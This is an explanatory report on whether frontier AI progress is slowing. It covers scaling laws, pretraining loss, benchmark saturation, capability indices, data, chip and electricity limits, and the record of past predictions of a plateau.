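# Whether AI progress at the frontier is slowing, and what that means for developers and investors

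## How frontier models improve and what would count as a plateau

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial-intelligence models of its time. The best known are large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These are networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that take in text and produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Since 2022, critics have repeatedly argued that these models are about to stop improving quickly, while the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed very large sums on the expectation that improvement will continue. The dispute is partly about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "plateau" for different things, including a training statistic, test scores, what customers get out of a product, and sales. A workable definition is a lasting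 fall in the rate of improvement on a stated measure, since nobody can test a claim that leaves out the measure.

### Three sources of improvement

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this process as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

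Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the well-graded behaviour more likely. RL suits work that a computer can mark, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest assistants.

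Inference compute is the computation a model spends while it answers. The simplest way to use more of it is repeated sampling, in which the model produces many separate answers to the same problem, and the problem counts as solved if any of them is right. The online chapter *Scaling Laws* describes experiments in which the success rate rose in line with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from 10 samples to 100 raised it about as much as going from 1 to 10. But someone still has to pick the right answer out of the hundred, which is easy for code with tests and hard for a legal strategy. Commercial "reasoning" models mostly write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer instead. With either method, a developer pays for inference compute again with every answer, whereas it pays for pretraining and RL once and spreads the cost over all later use.

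Pretraining alone does not explain the differences in capability between real models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives figures that Kaplan used to make this point. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability scale. GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3 but a worse capability score, 137 against 149. The effects of RL and inference compute are harder to separate from each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months around 2024.

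That overlap helps explain why people have talked past each other about a "wall". In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted in December, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agreed that there was a wall in the narrow sense that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But he thought the broader claim was false, because developers could now also scale the compute that a model uses after training.

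### Log-perplexity in one sentence

The standard measure of pretraining progress is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, a model might give "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.00, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.53, is the log-perplexity.

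Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 12.6, so the model was on average as unsure as if it faced twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a log-perplexity of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10. Researchers do the same calculation over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

Log-perplexity takes little compute to measure and, unlike an exam score, has no ceiling. But it depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) raises this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also raises a larger one, which is that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". It works best for tracking one developer's models on one fixed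 text. OpenAI recently published such a series, and Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that its loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The most widely used one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this curve to the results:

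L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove because several words could follow a phrase like "I really like". The term with N is the penalty for having a finite model, and the term with D is the penalty for training on finite data. Together they make up the reducible loss, the only part that more spending can lower.

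Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. The team's practical finding was that a developer with a bigger budget should enlarge model and data in equal proportion, so tenfold compute means multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Chinchilla, the model that gave the law its name, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. At that size the formula puts the model-size penalty at 0.083 and the data penalty at 0.163, or 0.247 in all. Tenfold compute would take Chinchilla to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty then falls by 32% and the data penalty by 28%, which leaves a reducible loss of 0.175, or 29% less. Further tenfold steps go the same way:

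| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10 times | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 100 times | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 1,000 times | 0.088 | 1.778 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original constants fit it poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Their own constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478, b = 0.3658) change the details of the curve but not its general shape, and imply that tenfold compute cuts the loss above E by about 34%.

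Loss follows a power law, so returns always diminish. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of what is left, which makes the absolute gains smaller each time (0.072, then 0.051, then 0.036). Plotted against compute on a linear axis, the curve has been flattening since the first model, including the years when language models went from curiosities to products, so flattening alone is not enough to show a plateau. A more informative test is whether loss falls as far as the law predicts for the compute used. Loss that settles well above the curve would be evidence of a technical stall. If loss follows the curve but stops falling because nobody will pay for the next tenfold increase in compute, the stall is due to budgets.

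A small change in loss also doesn't necessarily mean a small change in what a model can do. The first tenfold step in the table lowers total loss by only about 4%, and no formula translates that into abilities. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a blog post on the philosopher's writings, raises the possibility that inference compute has thresholds. Logarithmic returns may make heavy spending pointless for everyday use, but a $100,000 query could still be worth its price if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The post leaves open which of these possibilities holds.

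Loss can also be higher than it needs to be for commercial reasons. The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects millions of users may train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests, accepting a somewhat higher loss so that each answer costs less to generate.

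### Effective compute

The scaling law assumes a fixed training method, but methods improve. For example, Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tests. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) suggests reading the compute in a scaling law as "logical" compute, which leaves out how efficiently a developer carries out the work. On that reading, progress can stay economically worthwhile even as the returns to compute diminish, because the practical cost of each step can fall.

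Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency, which is the factor by which better software reduces the compute needed to reach the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same capability. A company that also doubled its physical compute in a year would therefore have about twelve times the effective compute. Progress can thus continue while hardware spending levels off.

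Estimates of software efficiency have two weaknesses. Outsiders infer efficiency from the capability gains that compute doesn't account for, so an error in the compute estimates also produces an error in the software estimate. A single multiplier also doesn't show how the gains vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines the switch to the Chinchilla recipe from an older one, which favoured bigger models over more data, and finds that the compute saved depends on the size of the compute budget. A sixfold average may therefore be accurate for the largest developers but misleading for smaller ones.

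### Measuring capability

Most capability claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, then 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. This apparent plateau is an example of benchmark saturation, which occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer registers improvement. Scores on a saturated benchmark show that models have mastered its contents, but not whether they are still getting better.

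The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. In the underlying method, Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, two units better 88% and three units better 95%, so a steady rise in capability produces smaller and smaller gains in score near the top. The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) stands at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

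The ECI makes it possible to compare models that were never given the same test, and to look for a change of pace over several years. It can also help separate gains from pretraining from other gains. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, from their pretraining loss and release date. At a given loss, models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, about half the overall yearly gain at the open-weight frontier. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models.

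The index has no natural unit, though, so a rise from 150 to 155 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 130 to 135. It also combines many abilities into one number, which its makers admit is inaccurate, and it inherits the bias of its benchmarks. Scores at the top of the scale are uncertain too. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, at 161, with an interval from 158 to 170.

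METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, chose a unit that people already understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ran from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code (8 hours). They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted, for each model,

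chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The value h, at which the model succeeds half the time, is its 50% time horizon. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. This does not mean that o3 could work unaided for two hours on anything. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, and models did worse on "messy" tasks with unclear feedback. The yardstick itself stretches too, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems.

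The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that some tasks that are quick for people are hard for AI, such as simple spatial reasoning, and vice versa. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart, so a steady doubling time could hide real changes in the pace of progress.

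The time horizon also saturates. Once a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, the test can no longer put an upper limit on its ability, and the margin of error grows sharply. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

### Five things people call a plateau

| Plateau in | What would show it | What can imitate it |
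|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Log-perplexity on a fixed text falls more slowly for several model generations | A preference for smaller, cheaper models; a new way of cutting text into tokens |
| Measured capability | The ECI or time horizon grows more slowly over many releases | Saturated benchmarks |
| Usefulness to buyers | Customers get little more done with new models than with old ones | Slow adoption; tasks that older models already did well |
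| Public releases | Smaller steps, or longer gaps, between models on sale | Models that developers hold back for reasons of safety, cost or strategy |
| Revenue | Sales grow more slowly for a sustained period | Price cuts under competition; a shortage of computing capacity |

None of these implies the next. In OpenAI's data, thezvi observes, pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable by other means. The same data include an internal model with a lower loss than any OpenAI has released, so public models can lag behind what the lab has built. That gap could widen if developers deliberately slow frontier work so that safety research can keep up, an approach called pacing that Pachocki and Kaplan both discuss.

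Usefulness and benchmark scores can improve at different rates because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, and much paid work is neither. Lee expects a growing gap between the capabilities that evaluators can measure and the ones people care about. A company that needs 99% reliability may gain nothing when a model improves from 60% to 90%, then a great deal from the last few points. If an older model already drafts a company's routine letters well, the company may never notice a newer model's improvements. Revenue depends as much on prices and competitors as on measured capability or usefulness. It can stagnate while models improve if several sellers improve together, and it can grow while models stall as more firms learn to use existing ones.

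A plateau in pretraining loss is a reason for developers to move money to RL or inference. A plateau in capability gives competitors time to catch up and reduces the extra amount a developer can charge for having the best model. Shareholders need revenue and profit, while investors who finance data centres need demand for computation, which could still come from heavy use of a model that has stopped improving. Nguyen and Fithian remark that METR's chart has presumably convinced many people of AI's future investment returns. The chart plots success at software tasks, so forecasting returns from it also requires assumptions about usefulness, prices and costs.

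## The case that scaling is running short of returns and inputs

The most prominent recent statement that scaling is meeting its limits is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. AI100 is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The twelve panel members, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, use "scaling" to mean building AI systems with ever more compute and data. According to the takeaways reprinted in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), scaling produced the chief advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that developers are running out of good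 data they have not already used and that the computing power behind a frontier model has become too expensive. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer.

The panel's claim is narrower than Constantin's headline that scaling was "running out of road". It concerns the inputs to one method, and the panel does not forecast a plateau in capability. The panel's last takeaway is that the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, if the current pace holds. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", but that is a complaint about returns on investment, one that investors could make even about a model that was improving quickly.

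People who think scaling is running short of returns and inputs mostly expect progress to slow rather than stop suddenly. They argue that each improvement takes several times the resources of the one before, while the supply of text, money, chips and electricity grows more slowly than that, so developers will eventually have to settle for smaller improvements.

### Each equal gain needs a multiple of the last budget

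The argument starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, under which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of a model's reducible loss. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, turns the law round to ask how much compute a given loss requires. If a developer always splits its budget well between model size and data, the law reduces to

L = E + K/C^κ, where κ = ab/(a + b)

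Here C is training compute, K is a constant, and a and b are the exponents for model size and data. The compute needed to reach a target loss L is proportional to (L − E)^(−1/κ). With the published Chinchilla exponents, κ is about 0.154 and 1/κ is about 6.5, so halving the reducible loss, L − E, takes about 91 times as much compute.

The compute needed for equal gains grows even faster. Starting from Chinchilla, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072. A second cut of the same size would require a further increase of more than 30 times, and a third would require a further increase of several thousand times.

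The severity of this problem depends heavily on κ, and researchers disagree on its value. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the same data, the increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss falls to about 49 times. Lu draws charts with a κ of only 0.063, which raises it to about 60,000 times.

Loss also doesn't measure capability directly. If equal percentage cuts in reducible loss produce roughly equal steps in capability, then each step costs a constant multiple of the last. That is a much milder form of diminishing returns, but steady progress still requires an exponentially growing budget. The remaining arguments are about whether the budget can keep growing that way.

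### The stock of human text is finite

Under the Chinchilla recipe, training data grows with the square root of compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the recipe requires about 2.2 times as much training text each year, but the amount people write does not grow that fast.

In the best-known projection, Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they kept training small models on extra data.

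A rough calculation supports these dates. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens in early 2022. The whole stock is about 214 times that, so a compute-optimal run that used all of it would need about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in late 2028, a little under seven years after Chinchilla. A developer that used 100 tokens per parameter, rather than Chinchilla's 20, would need only a fifth of that compute to use the whole stock, and so could do it a year sooner.

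Tripling the stock of text would delay the date it runs out by only about a year and a half. The growth rate of training runs matters more, but it is an outside estimate because developers publish few figures. If today's frontier runs are a tenth of the size outsiders believe, the date would also be about a year and a half later, and slower growth from now on would delay it further.

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that AI is running short of independent confirmation, such as a payment that cleared, a shipment that arrived, or a part that met its specification. A model can generate unlimited text, but nobody has checked whether that text is true. They argue that this shortage matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In their example, an agent buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery. If the websites and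 databases it uses respond correctly 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 53% of the time, and at 80% it succeeds only 26% of the time. Unreliable environments also make the training data less useful. In their model, 1,000 attempts in an environment that is right 80% of the time are worth only 800.

The idea is plausible, but the position paper doesn't estimate how much verified data exists or when developers will run short of it. Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, which runs commercial supply platforms, and they conclude that such platforms are an especially good source of the missing signal.

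### Money, chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give roughly the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for only about a quarter of that growth, and higher spending for the rest.

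Spending cannot grow like that for long. If a frontier run costs $500 million today and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost $1.75 billion after one year, $6.1 billion after two and $75 billion after four. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) puts total private investment in AI start-ups in 2024 at about $151 billion, so a single run in 2030 would cost about half that amount. A developer could stay on this path only if its investors expected the model to earn the money back before a better one replaced it.

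Chips are a separate limit, because developers cannot buy more than manufacturers make, however much they spend. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip reached the market, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute has been growing twice as fast, so the largest run's share of the world's new chips doubles each year. If that share were 1% today, it would reach 100% in under seven years. Long before then, training would start to take chips that developers need for serving customers and running experiments.

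The largest AI data centres are also growing more slowly than training compute. The biggest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, or about 2.2-fold growth a year. Developers can train across several sites or train for longer, but only up to a point, since a run that takes two years will be out of date when it finishes.

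Electricity limits growth more through its availability than its price. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. At $60 a megawatt-hour, running a gigawatt site for 90 days costs about $130 million, a small fraction of the tens of billions of dollars its chips cost. It is harder to find a gigawatt in one place, connect it and get permission to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers are already committing to the capacity they will have in late 2028. Local politics may slow construction further. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

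Epoch AI nevertheless expects these trends to continue through 2030. Training runs still use only part of the chip supply, so they can grow faster than the supply for some years yet. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are less sure. They consider it plausible that data or energy bottlenecks slow progress or bring it to a plateau by 2030, but also that it continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically.

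### Efficiency has to keep doubling

If budgets stop growing, developers can still increase compute by getting more of it from the same resources. Lu argues that this then becomes a requirement. The energy that a given amount of compute takes is that amount divided by the efficiency with which chips and software carry it out. Lu considers a developer with the same energy budget every year, whose efficiency doubles β times a year. After t years, the share of the original reducible loss that remains is

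X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

The expression inside the outer brackets is the total compute accumulated since the start, counting the starting stock as 1. Over ten years the formula gives these results:

| Efficiency doubles | Accumulated compute | Reducible loss left (κ = 0.063) | Reducible loss left (κ = 0.154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 | 86% | 69% |
| Every 24 months | 90 | 75% | 50% |
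| Every 16 months | 347 | 69% | 41% |

With no doublings, ten years of steady spending removes 14% to 31% of the reducible loss, most of it in the first few years. A doubling every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, raises this to 25% to 50%.

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that efficiency will keep doubling. Lu breaks efficiency down into silicon, number formats, model architecture and the systems that keep chips busy, and some of these have clear limits. Developers have saved a lot by switching from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and, in places, 4-bit ones, but a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more before it is a single bit.

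But Lu does not think scaling is ending. Hernandez and Brown found that algorithms for one image-recognition task doubled in efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU fell more than 280-fold in about two years, or roughly four doublings a year. Lu warns that these figures measure different things, but they do suggest that the field has met the required pace before. Software efficiency in training is also estimated to have improved faster than Moore's law.

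### Have returns already collapsed?

The arguments above predict what will happen if current trends continue. Two works from late 2025 quantify the stronger claim that returns have already dropped off, but neither holds up well.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, plots scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, against training compute and concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and used the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 to relate compute to accuracy. The curve levels off near 95%.

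Two points cannot show where a curve levels off, so the ceiling comes from the choice of formula. Shukla tried several other formulas, including the Gompertz and Richards curves, and takes their close agreement at high compute as a sign of robustness. Those curves all level off too, so their agreement is weak evidence for a ceiling.

The compute figures are also doubtful. Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude 4.1. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. The standard rule of 6 × parameters × tokens puts its training compute at 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about six times the figure Shukla used. Correcting that figure would shrink the tenfold gap between the two models to less than twofold and greatly change the curve's slope.

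The figure of 1 to 2 points is an average over the tail of the curve, where Shukla's returns fall from about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute to 3 and then to less than 1. The 12-point rate applies at 10^25 operations, where the curve is already at 90%, five points below its ceiling, so no model could gain 12 points from there.

The other claim comes from *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critique of predictions that superintelligence is near. The paper reports that the annual gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi lists sources for the spending figures but none for the MMLU gains. The 2021 gain matches the difference between GPT-3's 43.9% and the 60.0% that DeepMind's Gopher scored late that year.

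Even if both MMLU figures are right, they don't show that progress slowed. Guessing among MMLU's four options scores 25%, and its faulty questions cap the legitimate score at about 93.5%. In a hypothetical series of models that improves steadily, ability x rises by one unit a year from −1 in 2020, and the score is 25 + 68.5 × σ(x), where σ is the same S-shaped curve that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index.

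| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −1 | 43% | – |
| 2021 | 0 | 59% | 16 points |
| 2022 | 1 | 75% | 16 points |
| 2023 | 2 | 85% | 10 points |
| 2024 | 3 | 90% | 5 points |
| 2025 | 4 | 92% | 2 points |

The annual gain falls from 16 points to 2, a steeper drop than El Louadi's, even though the example assumes steady progress. The scores also stay within about two points of the real ones for GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A series like El Louadi's is therefore what steady progress would look like on this exam. This does not prove that real progress was steady, because the starting point and the yearly step were chosen to fit the real scores.

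Rescaling the scores to undo the flattening doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on where the ceiling is. A few hundred bad questions are enough to lower the ceiling so that an apparent slowdown becomes an acceleration. Suppose the 3.6-point gain of 2025 started from GPT-4o's 88.7%. Measured in log-odds, which stretch out the top of the scale, that gain is about two-thirds the size of the 2021 gain if the ceiling is 100%, but twice its size if the ceiling is 93.5%.

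Newer benchmarks run into the same problem within a couple of years. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Someone who saw only the coding scores would conclude that the leaders had all stopped at the same place. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, likewise finds that progress is outpacing the tests built to measure it.

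Progress in 2025 does not look slow on the ECI, which has no ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Still, the saturation reply only removes the evidence that progress slowed *per year*. It doesn't address the other half of El Louadi's comparison, the rise in spending. If models improve by one unit a year while each year's training run uses five times as much compute, then returns to compute are diminishing as the scaling law predicts, and the steady progress depends on the growth in compute. A sceptic can therefore give up both MMLU arguments and keep the stronger argument about inputs.

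### Ways round the data limit

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on repeated data. Up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. If this also holds for much larger models, four passes over the 300 trillion tokens would work almost as well as 1,200 trillion fresh tokens.

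Developers can also get more from each token by filtering out the spam, duplicates and boilerplate that make up much of the web. If filtering made each remaining token as useful as two of the old ones without reducing the number of tokens, the data term in the Chinchilla formula would fall by about 18%, the same as if the stock had doubled.

Synthetic data, meaning text that models write themselves, is more contested. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare material disappears and the output narrows. Ding and Wang cite this work, along with a paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, to support their claim that self-generated text loses touch with reality. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues mainly found that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human text instead of replacing it.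 Developers are in that position because they will keep the human text.

Even when synthetic data doesn't cause collapse, it may not add new information. It seems most useful where a computer can check it, as with a proof or a program that must pass tests, because the check supplies information the model did not have. Most of history, law and medicine has no such check. Stanford HAI finds that synthetic data has not replaced real data in pretraining, and considers better curation more promising.

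None of these methods would postpone the late-2028 date by much if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Doubling the usable data supports four times as much compute, or about ten months of growth. Making four passes over the data adds about 21 months. Combining four passes with a doubling from better selection would move the date to the first half of 2031.

### Which limits bind soonest

Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, could use much of the available text in a single training run. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If Colossus 2 trained one model for 90 days at 40% of peak, it would carry out about 4.6 × 10^27 operations. Under the Chinchilla recipe, that is enough to train a model with about 6 trillion parameters on 124 trillion tokens, roughly two-fifths of the estimated stock of text. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same number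 of operations would require 277 trillion tokens, or nearly all of the stock.

So there is just about enough public text for the largest training run that any single known site could manage, without repeating any. Four passes over that text would be enough for a run 16 times larger, which the largest sites would take about three and a half years to reach at 2.2-fold growth a year. Hardware therefore looks likely to limit scaling before the total quantity of text does, and money could limit it before either if investors refused to fund the next step. Hardware here includes electricity, because the two-year construction time applies to the power supply as well as the building.

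High-quality data may run out sooner. The AI100 panel warned about *new, high-quality* data, and a developer could run out of good mathematics or expert medical writing while most of the 300 trillion tokens of public text sat unused. Nobody has published an estimate for those categories as detailed as the one for all public text, so it is hard to say how soon they might run out.

A binding limit on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. Suppose training compute could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips, at 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, which is what matters under a scaling law, physical compute would then grow at 57% of its former pace. If software efficiency also kept improving about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year instead of 30-fold, or at about 80% of its former pace on the same scale.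 The real slowdown could be larger, because researchers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to better training methods.

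## The case that progress will continue or speed up

Most people who expect fast progress to continue agree that each equal cut in loss takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before, and that text, chips and electricity are limited. But a developer can also improve a model with better data, better algorithms, more RL or more inference compute, and optimists think critics keep mistaking trouble with one of these for trouble with all of them. They can also point to almost five years of failed predictions that progress would plateau.

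### The record of plateau calls

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title soon proved wrong as a forecast of measured capability. A year later GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the MMLU exam, against 60.0% for Gopher, one of the strongest models when the essay appeared. Marcus had argued that scaling laws were observed regularities that might not last, that the measures which improved with scale did not capture comprehension, and that developers would need to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

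The essay itself is harder to grade because it gave no date or score. Its criticism of reliability has held up better. Three years later, METR's time horizons at 80% success were still several times shorter than those at 50%. Developers have also given their models symbolic tools such as code interpreters and proof checkers, but they added these tools to large networks and did not cut back on scaling.

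Claims of a slowdown in late 2024 were more specific. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a conference talk that December, he predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end because there is only one internet to train on. *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, collected broader versions of the claim. Marcus called it a fantasy that scaling would turn language models into human-level AI, and Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face thought that "bigger is better" was reaching its limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that there was no wall.

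I'd be wrong to lump these together, and so would anyone keeping score.

Sutskever was largely right about pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly the same pretraining loss. But he also named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors, and OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, two months before the press reports. The frontier then advanced roughly twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as it had before reasoning models. Readers who took the reports to mean that capability had plateaued were wrong, and Altman's reply was right only about capability.

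OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 30 times GPT-4o's price for input text. On Anthropic's internal capability scale, GPT-4.5 was a real improvement on GPT-4o, but a smaller one than reinforcement learning (RL) had already produced in o1. Pretraining still worked, although many reviewers took GPT-4.5's modest improvement as proof that it had stopped working. But a larger pretraining run was a poor use of money that year compared with RL.

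GPT-5 caused wider disappointment in August 2025, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, by as much as the frontier advances in an average year. Many users had already seen part of that gain in o3, released in April. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 15 points a year, close to the pace since the first reasoning models.

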